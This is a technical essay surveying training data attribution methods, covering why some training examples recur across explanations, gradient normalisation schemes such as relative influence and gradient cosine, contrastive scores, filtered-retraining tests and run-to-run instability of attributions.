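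The squared distance between a query $q$ and a point $x$ shows where hubs come from:

$$\|x-q\|^2=\|q\|^2+\|x\|^2-2\,x\cdot q.$$

For a given query, the first term is the same for all points. The second depends only on the point, so a point near the centre of the data has an advantage for every query. Only the last term measures how well the query and the point match. For normally distributed points in 100 dimensions, $\|x\|^2$ has a standard deviation of about 14 and $2\,x\cdot q$ one of about 20, so a third of the variance in the squared distances is common to all queries. In 3 dimensions, a query usually has some points so close to it that this advantage hardly matters, but in 100 dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, and a small advantage can decide the ranking.

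The cosine ignores $\|x\|$, and using it removed the hubs for these normally distributed points. But the hubs remained when all coordinates lay between 0 and 1. Those points all lie on the same side of the origin and so share a direction, like queries whose gradients have a common part. *NeighborRetr* (2025), a method for reducing hubness in searches across images and text, measures how central a point is by its average cosine with other points, which equals its dot product with the average direction. *GICDM* also reports that giving all points equal length does not eliminate hubs in data that are not normally distributed.

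Real data often have hubs too. Radovanović and colleagues counted how often each point appeared among the nearest neighbours of other points, and found the counts skewed towards a few points in nearly all of 50 datasets. In a collection of 2,000 film reviews, the skewness was 8.8 even with cosine similarity. Hubs were usually close to the centre of a cluster rather than the centre of the whole dataset. If gradients behave in the same way, each type of query might have its own recurring training examples.

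Compressing the gradients would probably not reduce hubness. Hubness depends mainly on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the data vary, and random projection preserves the dot products that produce the ranking. According to *GICDM*, a larger sample doesn't remove hubs either.

No published study appears to have measured hubness in loss gradients, so it remains a plausible but unproven cause of overlap. Gradients have very many dimensions and often share a direction, which makes hubs likely. But their intrinsic dimension may be far lower than the number of parameters, and the shared direction may be meaningful, as it seems to be for slope questions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* uses the term "nuisance hubs" for points that are near neighbours of many others only because all distances in high dimensions are similar. One could test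 whether recurring training examples are nuisance hubs by retraining without the most frequent ones and checking whether the predictions they supposedly explain change.

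## Dividing out an example's overall effect

Dividing a gradient dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine, which removes the advantage of a long gradient. For the earlier query $(1,0.2)$, the typical example $a=(1,0)$ has a cosine of 0.98, higher than the outlier $o=(4,4)$ at 0.83.

Gradient length is only one measure of an example's overall effect. Other measures can produce different rankings, and some take far more computation.

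### Relative influence

Barshan and colleagues derived their normalised score, relative influence (RelatIF), by asking which training example can change the query's loss the most if the model may change only by a fixed amount.

Suppose $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$. In the influence function's approximation, the parameters move by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_z$ and the query's loss changes by $-\epsilon\,I(q,z)$, where

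$$I(q,z)=g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

is the influence function without the factor $1/n$. If the parameters may move by a distance of at most $\delta$, the extra weight has a limit:

$$|\epsilon|\,\|H^{-1}g_z\|\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\epsilon|\le\frac{\delta}{\|H^{-1}g_z\|}.$$

The change in the query's loss is proportional to $\epsilon$, so it is largest at this limit, where its size is $\delta\,|I(q,z)|/\|H^{-1}g_z\|$. Since $\delta$ is the same for every training example, it doesn't affect the ranking, and the score is

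$$\frac{I(q,z)}{\|H^{-1}g_z\|}.$$

An outlier moves the parameters a long way for each unit of weight, so it reaches the limit after very little extra weight.

Another version limits the change in the model's losses instead of its parameters. It requires the average squared change in loss to stay below $\delta^2$, where the average covers the training inputs with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For an example with gradient $g$, the loss changes by $-\epsilon\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$. The average of its square is

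$$\epsilon^2\,g_z^{\top}H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]\,H^{-1}g_z=\epsilon^2\,g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_z=\epsilon^2\,I(z,z).$$

The middle step replaces $H$ with $\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$, the Fisher information matrix, which is close to the Hessian when the model's predictions match the data well. $I(z,z)$ is the example's influence on itself. The limit on $\epsilon$ is now $\delta/\sqrt{I(z,z)}$, and the score becomes

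$$\frac{I(q,z)}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}}.$$

Both scores are cosines, apart from a factor that depends only on the query. The parameter version is the cosine between $g_q$ and $H^{-1}g_z$, and the loss version is the cosine between $H^{-1/2}g_q$ and $H^{-1/2}g_z$. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, both give the same ranking as the cosine between the gradients $g_q$ and $g_z$.

They can disagree when the curvature differs between directions. For example, the earlier case has curvature 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, training examples $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, and the query $(1,0.2)$, which is almost parallel to $a$.

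| Score | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1 | 20 |
| Divided by gradient length | 1 | 20 |
| Divided by change in losses | 1 | 2 |
| Divided by change in parameters | 1 | 0.2 |

Only limiting the change in parameters ranks $a$ first. Dividing by gradient length has no effect here, because both gradients already have length 1 and the inverse Hessian enlarges $b$ afterwards. Limiting the change in losses penalises $b$ only mildly, because moving the parameters in a flat direction barely changes the losses. The loss version does have a theoretical advantage, because its score stays the same when a network's weights are rescaled without changing its predictions, whereas distances between parameters can change.

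### Overlap and retraining

The two versions behaved similarly in Barshan and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how many different training images appeared in the explanations for 10,000 queries. The last row repeats the earlier calculation for random sets.

| Method | MNIST, top 1 | MNIST, top 5 | CIFAR-10, top 1 | CIFAR-10, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 4,984 | 2,279 | 4,869 |
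| Relative influence, parameters | 8,582 | 29,317 | 8,264 | 26,381 |
| Relative influence, losses | 8,776 | 30,431 | 8,336 | 26,550 |
| Random sets (calculated) | about 9,210 | about 33,900 | about 9,060 | about 31,600 |

Relative influence reaches between 83% and 95% of the number expected by chance. The images it selects on MNIST are more typical, as on CIFAR-10. The model gave the labels of its top-ranked images an average probability of about 0.93, compared with 0.17 for those ranked highest by influence functions. In the toy problem with points in a plane, relative influence raised the number of training examples that ever ranked first from six to 66.

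Choosing examples at random would also produce high counts, so Barshan and colleagues checked whether the selected examples mattered. For each of 100 queries to the MNIST model, a logistic regression, they removed the top-ranked training image and retrained with the same random seed. The last column shows the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the training losses.

| Method | Rise in the query's loss | Change in parameters | Change in training losses |
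|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, parameters | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence, losses | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The image chosen by relative influence keeps about four fifths of the effect on the query, with about a tenth of the parameter change. The tenfold difference in parameter change is clear, but the effects on the query have standard errors of around 0.0025, which are too large to establish whether relative influence loses a fifth of the effect or whether it beats the nearest neighbour.

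A few queries also seem to account for much of the result. Dividing the average rise in loss by the average parameter change gives about 0.3 for influence functions and 2 for relative influence. But when Barshan and colleagues calculated this ratio for each query and averaged the results, they got 0.31 and 0.46, with standard errors of about 0.2.

The difference is easier to see in individual explanations. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to guess which language a surname comes from, and it correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The training names with the highest influence scores included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that the model mistook for Japanese. Relative influence instead returned names such as Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov, which end in "kov", like the query. In another case, an image classifier mistook a red truck for a car, and relative influence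 returned red cars of a similar shade and shape.

The misclassified Russian names may be more useful to someone looking for faults in the model. Barshan and colleagues accept this and suggest that a data scientist with suspect data may want to see both lists.

### Gradient cosine and the identical class test

Hanawa and colleagues also evaluated relative influence with their identical class test, which checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicts. Their identical subclass test is harder. It randomly merges the original classes into two new ones, trains a model on those, and checks whether the top-ranked example comes from the query's original class. If cats and frogs are merged, for example, a frog is not an acceptable explanation for a cat.

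| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence, losses | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Normalisation helps with and without the Hessian, and the plain gradient cosine does best. But the scores averaged for relative influence vary widely. In the identical class test, relative influence scored at least 0.96 on the two text datasets, while on CIFAR-10 it scored 0.12 with a small convolutional network and 0.13 with logistic regression, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance.

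This is hard to reconcile with Barshan and colleagues' sensible-looking results on the same dataset. Correcting for curvature can't be the whole problem, because Hanawa and colleagues' scores on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.93 and 0.99 when they replaced the Hessian in the cosine with a Fisher information matrix. The failure probably has more to do with how they computed or damped the Hessian, but it does show that dividing by a badly estimated denominator can leave a method little better than guessing.

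The gradient cosine's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because in a logistic regression the cosine between two gradients has the cosine between the prediction errors as one of its factors. Suppose a model gives a query probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, so it predicts the first. The query's error vector is $(-0.3,0.2,0.1)$. A training example of the first class with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the error vector $(-0.2,0.1,0.1)$, and its cosine with the query's vector is 0.98. For a training example of the second class with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the cosine is −0.65.

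The cosine between error vectors is never negative when the labels match, so the score inherently favors the right class. Hanawa and colleagues found that this cosine alone did about as well as chance on the subclass test, and they conclude that the rest of the gradient is essential. The identical class test also doesn't measure how much the examples returned for different predictions overlap, since a method could pass it by returning the same dog for every dog and the same cat for every cat.

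*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) later reported similar results for the two kinds of score. Influence functions often returned atypical, high-loss images, while the gradient cosine selected visually similar ones that were easier to interpret.

### Unit length in a large language model

In their smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues compared a plain gradient dot product with several combinations of TrackStar's corrections.

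| Corrections | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with the fact in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 11.4% | 0.35% |
| Unit length | 0.266 | 35.8% | 0.65% |
| Unit length and curvature from training gradients | 0.290 | 39.9% | 0.85% |
| Unit length and optimizer's estimate of gradient size | 0.300 | 41.3% | 0.71% |
| All of TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90% |

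Scaling the gradients to length 1 accounts for two thirds of the total gain in mean reciprocal rank, although the share might have differed if Chang and colleagues had added the corrections in another order. The effect was even larger in the full pretraining corpus, where passages vary much more in length. Without this scaling, the mean reciprocal rank there was only 0.003.

The rise in the answer's probability is surprising because relative influence deliberately gives up some effect on the query to avoid a large effect on everything else. The sentences it selects still changed the prediction more. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation removes noise, because many of the sentences it demotes had high scores but little effect on the answer.

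Their test may make normalisation look somewhat better than it is. They measured the effect with one step of Adafactor, the optimizer used in pretraining, which normally caps the size of each update. A passage with a very large gradient may therefore have less effect in this test than its gradient would suggest.

### Restoring credit to learned examples

Normalisation also raises the scores of examples the model has already learned. Hammoudeh and Lowd rescale every gradient in an existing method to length 1 and call the result renormalised influence. For influence functions, this means dividing by $\|g_z\|$ instead of $\|H^{-1}g_z\|$. For TracInCP, it turns the sum of dot products into a sum of cosines, which they call gradient aggregated similarity (GAS).

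In the earlier example with three checkpoints, GAS gives the learned example twice the outlier's score at every checkpoint, including the last, where the outlier's dot product was 450 times the learned example's. GAS also scales the query's gradient to length 1. This doesn't affect a ranking from a single checkpoint, but in a sum over checkpoints it prevents those where the query had a high loss from outweighing the others.

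This solved the problem with the handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. After renormalisation, all the methods Hammoudeh and Lowd tested consistently filled the top five places with zeros.

They also tested attacks on a sentiment classifier, in which 50 planted training examples among about 67,000 made the model misjudge a particular film review. On a scale where 1 means a method ranked every planted example above the rest, influence functions scored 0.005, TracInCP 0.316 and GAS 0.996. Because the planted examples are known to have caused the mistake, these scores are strong evidence that large gradients can keep a method from finding the examples responsible. *FrED* (2026), which estimates influence with the help of knowledge graphs, uses renormalised influence as a baseline.

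Dividing by the length of the whole gradient can still let a few layers dominate. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's image classifiers, the first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the query gradient's length. Dividing each layer's gradient by its own length gives the other layers more weight, and this version usually did best when Hammoudeh and Lowd removed highly ranked images from unmanipulated data.

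Scaling by layer doesn't help when the relevant part of a passage is a few tokens that the model already predicts well. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* corrects each token instead. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, is $1-p$ times the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds:

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Bigl(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr).$$

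The gradient for a token that states a fact and has a probability of 0.99 is multiplied by 0.01, while the gradient for an irrelevant token with a probability of 0.1 is multiplied by 0.9. Computing the gradients from the log-odds removes this difference.

The paper tests the idea on a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on invented facts, so that the documents responsible for each answer are known. In one test, 50 documents stated each fact and others imitated the wording of the questions. Ranking by the gradient dot product placed, on average, only 1% of the right documents in the top 50 for a query. Using log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%. Gradient cosine and TrackStar, which do scale whole documents to length 1, never found more than 35% of the right documents in the task with invented functions.

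The improvement on real facts was smaller but still large. Retraining the model without the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered its factual accuracy by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with log-odds gradients.

### What the denominators cost

Normalising a stored, projected gradient adds almost no computation. Calculating the length of a vector of 65,536 numbers takes about 131,000 operations, while computing the gradient of a 440-token passage in an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $2\times10^{13}$.

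Relative influence takes more computation than an ordinary influence function because both of its denominators contain $H^{-1}g_z$. It requires a curvature product for every training example, rather than one per query. If each product took an hour, computing them for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take almost six years.

Hammoudeh and Lowd are too pessimistic in calling relative influence computationally intractable for this reason. Barshan and colleagues computed the denominators in advance, using approximations based on K-FAC only for this part of the score. In a layer with equally many inputs and outputs, K-FAC can transform each token's inputs and output gradients before combining them. This takes about two thirds as many operations as computing the gradient, and the resulting denominators can be reused for all future queries.

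Compression removes most of the remaining computation. TrackStar already multiplies every stored gradient by $R^{-1/2}$, and the length of the result is the denominator in the loss version of relative influence. Chang and colleagues therefore describe their scaling to unit length as equivalent to that version, though the equivalence holds only for their approximate curvature matrix.

### What normalisation gives up

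A normalised score estimates a training example's effect per unit of change in the model, rather than the full effect of removing it. In the calculation with $a$ and $o$, removing $o$ would raise the query's loss almost five times as much as removing $a$, yet $a$ has the higher cosine.

Normalisation can discard a lot of information. In the model from the start, which has only one parameter, every cosine is either 1 or −1. The training examples 1, 2 and 3 had influence estimates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 for the query 3, but after normalisation they tie for first place.

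In large networks, renormalising may lose less than this suggests, because the unnormalised estimates are already poor. Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked the training images of two CIFAR-10 classes for a query the model sometimes got wrong, removed the highest-ranked share and retrained 20 models. Over five pairs of classes, the renormalised rankings raised the error rate on the query at least as much as the original ones at every share they tried. But removing a large group tests something different from removing one example, and the advantage over ordinary influence functions narrowed as the groups got larger.

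Normalisation also demotes examples that do have a large effect on the model. The explanation may then omit an example that caused the prediction, as relative influence often did with the relabelled text messages.

Recurring examples can be real causes of predictions even when their gradients are no larger than those of other examples. Han and colleagues removed the 10% of music segments with the highest average scores over all generated pieces, then fine-tuned their generators again. The average log-probability per token of the generated pieces fell by 0.001 to 0.019 more than after random removal, across all four models and both attribution methods tested. Taking the cosine would hardly have lowered these segments' rankings, since it left the common part of the scores in these models almost unchanged.

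Han and colleagues instead subtract each training example's average score over all queries. With the gradients $(1,0.2)$ and $(0.2,1)$ as queries, the outlier $o$ scores 4.8 for both, so subtraction reduces both scores to 0. Example $a$ scores 1 and 0.2, which become 0.4 and −0.4, so it now ranks first for the first query, which it matches. However, adding a third query, $(0.2,-1)$, for which $o$ scores −3.2, lowers the outlier's average to 2.1. For the first query, $o$ then scores 2.7 after subtraction and $a$ scores 0.5. The outlier ranks first again because subtraction removes what the queries have in common but not the effect of a long gradient.

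The result also depends on which queries go into the average. Han and colleagues also subtracted an average for each group of similar pieces. When they grouped pieces by musical genre instead of by clusters in the scores, about half of the top 50 segments for a piece changed with dot products and cosines, and 20 to 36% with the methods that correct for curvature.

In language models, normalisation can favour very short texts. Suppose one token in a passage has a gradient that points the same way as the query's, while the other tokens' gradients have the same magnitude but are orthogonal to the query's and to one another. The dot product is the same for any passage length, but the cosine is $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a passage of $T$ tokens. A four-token fragment scores 0.5 and a 400-token passage scores 0.05, even though both contain the same relevant token.

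Cosine similarity can also be unreliable for examples that the model predicts almost perfectly. Their gradients are tiny, so rounding errors and other noise may largely determine the direction. A dot product gives such an example a score near zero, whereas a cosine gives its direction as much weight as any other. Adding a small constant to each gradient's length before dividing would limit this problem, but a larger constant also restores some of the advantage of long gradients.

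## Whether a recurring example can explain a single prediction

Normalisation treats recurring examples as something to suppress. That makes sense only if a good explanation has to differ from one prediction to the next, and the usual argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a prediction should say why the model gave this output and not another.
2. An example that appears in the explanations of most predictions doesn't distinguish between them.
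3. The top-k sets of different queries overlap heavily.
4. So top-k sets fail as explanations of individual predictions.

The first premise compares two possible outputs for one query, while the second compares two queries. An example can pass the first test and fail the second. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment, the 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes explain why the model calls a new zero an airplane and not a frog, but they also explain why it does so for every other zero. The second premise therefore needs its own justification.

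One justification is that a recurring example carries little information about the query. If an example appears in a share $s$ of all top-k sets, finding it in one of them gives $\log_2(1/s)$ bits about which query that set belongs to. That is 6.6 bits for an example in 1% of the sets, 1 bit for an example in half of them, and nothing for an example in all of them. A user who sees the same mislabelled image under every prediction learns something about the model only the first time.

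However, a training example that affects many predictions is still a cause of each one. The four children left in Koh and Liang's hospital records would presumably rank highly for most of the children the model misclassified. A developer would want to know this, because correcting the records could fix many errors at once. An attribution method that hid the four children because they recur would be less useful for this purpose.

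Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, took 20 news summaries in which a model had named people who did not appear in the article, and searched for the training examples that caused these errors. After they removed the 50,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, the share of summaries with such names fell from 18% to 5%. Much of the data that caused the 20 errors must also have caused errors in other summaries.

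The third premise depends on the score, not just on the model and its data. Barshan and colleagues greatly reduced overlap by normalising the scores, using the same model and queries. But some overlap remains even with better methods. Ruis and colleagues also normalised their scores, and the slope documents still recurred.

A recurring example can explain why a model makes a certain kind of prediction, but not why its predictions for two queries differ. If the same training image has the highest attribution score for a picture the model classifies as a cat and for one it classifies as a dog, something else must account for the difference.

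### Faithfulness, specificity and plausibility

Three standards for judging an explanation are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if its examples affected the prediction, specific if they affected this prediction more than others, and plausible if a person finds them convincing.

Faithfulness is hard to test by removing one example at a time, because training examples can substitute for each other. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, describe a classifier whose boundary depends on two neighbouring training examples of the same class. Removing both changes the boundary completely, but removing only one has almost no effect, so an explanation that names the pair would count as unfaithful under a leave-one-out test.

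It is hard to require a different explanation for each prediction when many predictions have the same cause. Karthikeyan and Søgaard added a small trigger pattern to 100 training images of zeros and relabelled them as ones. They then used 100 zeros with the same trigger as queries. At five training examples per explanation, there are 500 places to fill and only 100 poisoned images, so the explanations must repeat poisoned images or include clean ones that had little to do with the error.

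Plausibility can conflict with faithfulness. An example closer to the boundary between the classes may affect the prediction more than an exact copy of the query in the training data, even though most people would expect to see the copy at the top of the list. Examples of the opposite class can matter just as much. A model that learns to recognise strings containing the letter "a" also learns from strings without it, which is why Karthikeyan and Søgaard reject the identical class test.

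### Contrastive scores

The first premise asks why the model gave one output and not another, and a contrastive score measures this directly. Suppose a query has a correct output, whose loss has gradient $g_+$, and a wrong output, whose loss has gradient $g_-$. The contrastive score of training example $z$ is its influence on the correct output minus its influence on the wrong one:

$$g_+^{\top}H^{-1}g_z-g_-^{\top}H^{-1}g_z=(g_+-g_-)^{\top}H^{-1}g_z.$$

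A positive score means training on $z$ made the correct output more likely relative to the wrong one. Ladhak and colleagues subtract in the opposite order because they want to find the data that caused an error.

Anything the two gradients share cancels. For example, let the Hessian be the identity matrix, with $g_+=(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $g_-=(0.8,0,0.6)$. The first coordinate stands for what both outputs have in common, such as topic and format.

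| Training example | Gradient | Score, correct output | Score, wrong output | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same format only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Supports the correct output | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Supports the wrong output | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Outlier | (10, 3, 1) | 9.8 | 8.6 | 1.2 |

Among the three examples with gradients of length 1, the one that matches only the format ranks first for the correct output. The contrast reduces its score to zero, but the outlier still ranks first because its gradient is long. Scaling the outlier's gradient to length 1 lowers its contrastive score to 0.11, so in this case the relevant example ranks first only with both corrections.

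With only two classes, the contrast changes nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $u$ its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With the usual loss,

$$g_+=-(1-p)\nabla u,\qquad g_-=p\,\nabla u,\qquad g_+-g_-=\frac{g_+}{1-p}.$$

The contrast divides every score in the query's row by the same number, $1-p$, so the ranking doesn't change. For Nematov and colleagues' dog-and-fish classifier, contrastive influence functions would have exactly the same overlap as ordinary ones.

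Text generation is different because there are many ways to make the right answer more likely without making a particular wrong one less likely. To test the contrast on text, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in a summarisation dataset, in one case replacing "London" with "Belfast" in 1,234 reference summaries (0.6% of the training data). They took five generated summaries with this error, corrected each by hand, and looked for the altered training examples.

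The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every altered example ranks above all others and 0.6 for random ranking. TracIn scored 2. The full method, which combines the contrast with a few steps of training on the queries and a classifier fitted to the resulting scores, reached 96. It scored 86 without the classifier and 18 without the contrast (apparently with the classifier also removed). Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2 to 87.

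A contrastive score can still return the same examples for different queries. If two sentences both require "himself" and not "herself", $g_+-g_-$ may point in nearly the same direction for both, and the same training sentences can rank first. Someone also has to choose which wrong output to compare with the correct one, and that choice may change which examples rank first. "Why Paris and not Lyon?" and "Why Paris and not Germany?" are about the same prediction but may have different answers in the training data.

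### Testing attribution by filtered retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used contrastive scores to test whether influence functions find the training data a model learned something from. They trained one model on the full data and another without any of the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences very likely caused the difference on these queries, so a good method should rank those sentences highly.

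The methods tested were gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, each with compressed gradients scaled to length 1. The GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and each search covered 5 million sentences. The table gives the results for the largest training set. Its last three columns show the share of the top ten sentences, ranked by contrastive score, that had the construction in question.

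| Construction | Accuracy, full and filtered model | Queries kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98%, 91% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86%, 54% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59%, 45% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75%, 50% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

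K-FAC did best throughout, but gradient similarity was not always the weakest, since it clearly beat TrackStar on the word order of questions. The figures for that construction are the least certain because the automatic filter was inaccurate. In a manual check of 100 sentences, 62% of those the filter selected had the construction, and it missed 38% of the sentences that had it.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

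Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave results similar to the contrast for "there are few" and for questions, but it found far fewer of the right training sentences for reflexives and for words like "anymore". Needing the contrast is a limitation in practice, because someone who wants to explain an ordinary prediction usually has no matching wrong sentence and may not know which output is correct.

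A method can also pass this test without tracing any influence. Keyword search, using the same contrast, scored 100% on the reflexives. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so once the shared words cancel, the search presumably just looks for sentences with the right pronoun. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other two constructions.

A more informative comparison is between queries that depended on the removed sentences and queries that did not. If a method only matched surface features, it would return sentences with the construction equally often for both. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC nearly always returned more of these sentences when the model had learned the construction from them, but the difference was small for reflexives and questions.

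Facts were harder to attribute. For models trained on general text and on Wikipedia, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland", along with many that mentioned only one. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts with the general corpus, and at most 26% with Wikipedia. These figures would probably be lower in a realistic search. The Wikipedia corpus has 196 million sentences, but the search covered only 5 million of them plus all those about the fact, so the relevant sentences were ranked against about 40 times fewer others than in a full search.

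With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one part of the fact. About 22% had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling to length 1, which favors very short texts.

But a model doesn't always get a fact right because a training sentence states it. The Wikipedia model correctly predicted 659 of the facts that its corpus supported, and it still got 398 of those right after filtering. The filters may have missed some wordings, but the correct predictions could also have come from how often a name appears or from related facts. In such cases, sentences that mention only "Warsaw" may explain the prediction faithfully, even if they look like a poor explanation.

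### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) tested whether the top examples change with the subject of the queries. They collected 118 passages about animal welfare that a group of volunteers had added to Wikipedia articles about companies, politicians and other subjects. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model on these passages and 118 random ones from other Wikipedia articles, and used MAGIC to calculate the influence of each passage.

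For 80 questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers, which would happen by chance about once in 1,250 tries. For 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, four to six of the top ten came from the volunteers, about as many as expected by chance. Brazilek and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds and got this result every time.

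So the ranking depends on the subject. However, each top ten was for a whole set of questions, so it is unclear whether the ranking would differ between two questions about animal welfare. The result is also weak evidence about the edits themselves, because the random passages had nothing to do with animal welfare, and any text on the subject might have ranked as highly. One author belongs to the group of volunteers.

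Brazilek and colleagues also ran TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 36 of the volunteers' passages and 36 others from the same articles. This time they ranked passages separately for each question. The volunteers' passages filled 68% of the top five places for questions about animal welfare and 52% for general questions. The difference is much smaller than with MAGIC, perhaps because passages from the same article have more in common, though the model and the method differed too.

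### Different training runs, different examples

The individual passages in the MAGIC rankings varied from seed to seed. A passage about a restaurant chain's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens was in the top ten for four of the five seeds, and several others were there for three. Yet within every run, the scores almost perfectly predicted the effect of leaving out groups of passages. Attribution scores that are accurate for one model may therefore not hold for another trained on the same data.

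Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured this instability for six methods by training small convolutional networks on about 1,000 images of digits or 800 images of letters. For each query, they took the highest-scoring 10% of training examples and checked how many were also in the top 10% for a second network. They repeated the comparison with scores averaged over 20 networks. Two random selections would share 10% of their examples on average.

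| Method | Digits, single networks | Digits, averages of 20 | Letters, single networks | Letters, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 17% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Influence function | 29% | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| TracInCP | 62% | 82% | 61% | 83% |
| Representer points | 68% | 93% | 62% | 83% |
| Gradient dot product | 58% | 87% | 65% | 78% |
| Gradient cosine | 62% | 89% | 35% | 62% |

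Scores can be highly correlated even when the top examples change. On the letters, gradient cosine scores from two networks had a correlation of 0.99, but only 35% of the examples in the top tenth were the same. Explanations use far fewer than a tenth of the training examples, so they may change even more. Stability also doesn't prove quality, because a method that returned the same outliers for every query and every network would be perfectly stable.

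Averaging over 20 networks helped most methods but not influence functions, and did little for leave-one-out effects. Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out effects are unfit as a gold standard. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, think they are merely noisy. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the average outcome very little, while outcomes vary a lot between runs.

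Measuring the effect of a single example can take tens of thousands of training runs. Suppose removing the example raises a query's loss by 0.001 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would then take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. In an experiment small enough to repeat many times, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated in individual runs but clearly correlated when averaged across runs.

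They therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes over training runs. The change can be in the average or in another property, such as the spread. In a regression with one input, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Which point counts as more influential depends on how one measures the difference between distributions.

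*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. Removing one training example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of all runs and otherwise has no effect. The two removals have the same average effect, but someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first. The paper proposes measuring influence by how easily a statistical test can tell runs with the example from runs without it.

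Averaging over runs is a problem when explaining a single prediction, because the prediction comes from one particular model and the average describes what the training data tends to produce. If an example mattered in this run but would not have mattered in most others, the average hides a real cause. Averages are more useful to a developer who wants to change the data and retrain, since the next run will have different random choices. In one of Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments, removing 5,000 images based on scores averaged over ten models improved an image classifier more than removing 5,000 based on a single model's scores.

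Attribution results can vary even when the model is fixed. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* used the direction of the gradients to identify which attempts at a task had taught a model a certain behaviour. For one model, this method scored 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. With a fresh set of attempts generated by the same model, the score was 0.53, no longer distinguishable from chance.

Attributing predictions to groups of examples may help a little. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data whose training tasks come from a known set of generating mechanisms. Summing the scores of all tasks from each mechanism made rankings slightly more consistent across seeds and checkpoints. Stability, as the paper measures it, rose from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions and from 0.80 to 0.84 for TracIn.

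### What users say they want

Developers also seem to prefer attribution to groups of training examples over attribution to single ones. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) found this general preference among 31 model developers, whom they surveyed after interviewing ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment. The developers also wanted attributions to be reliable and stable, and to let them follow their own hunches when looking for a fault.

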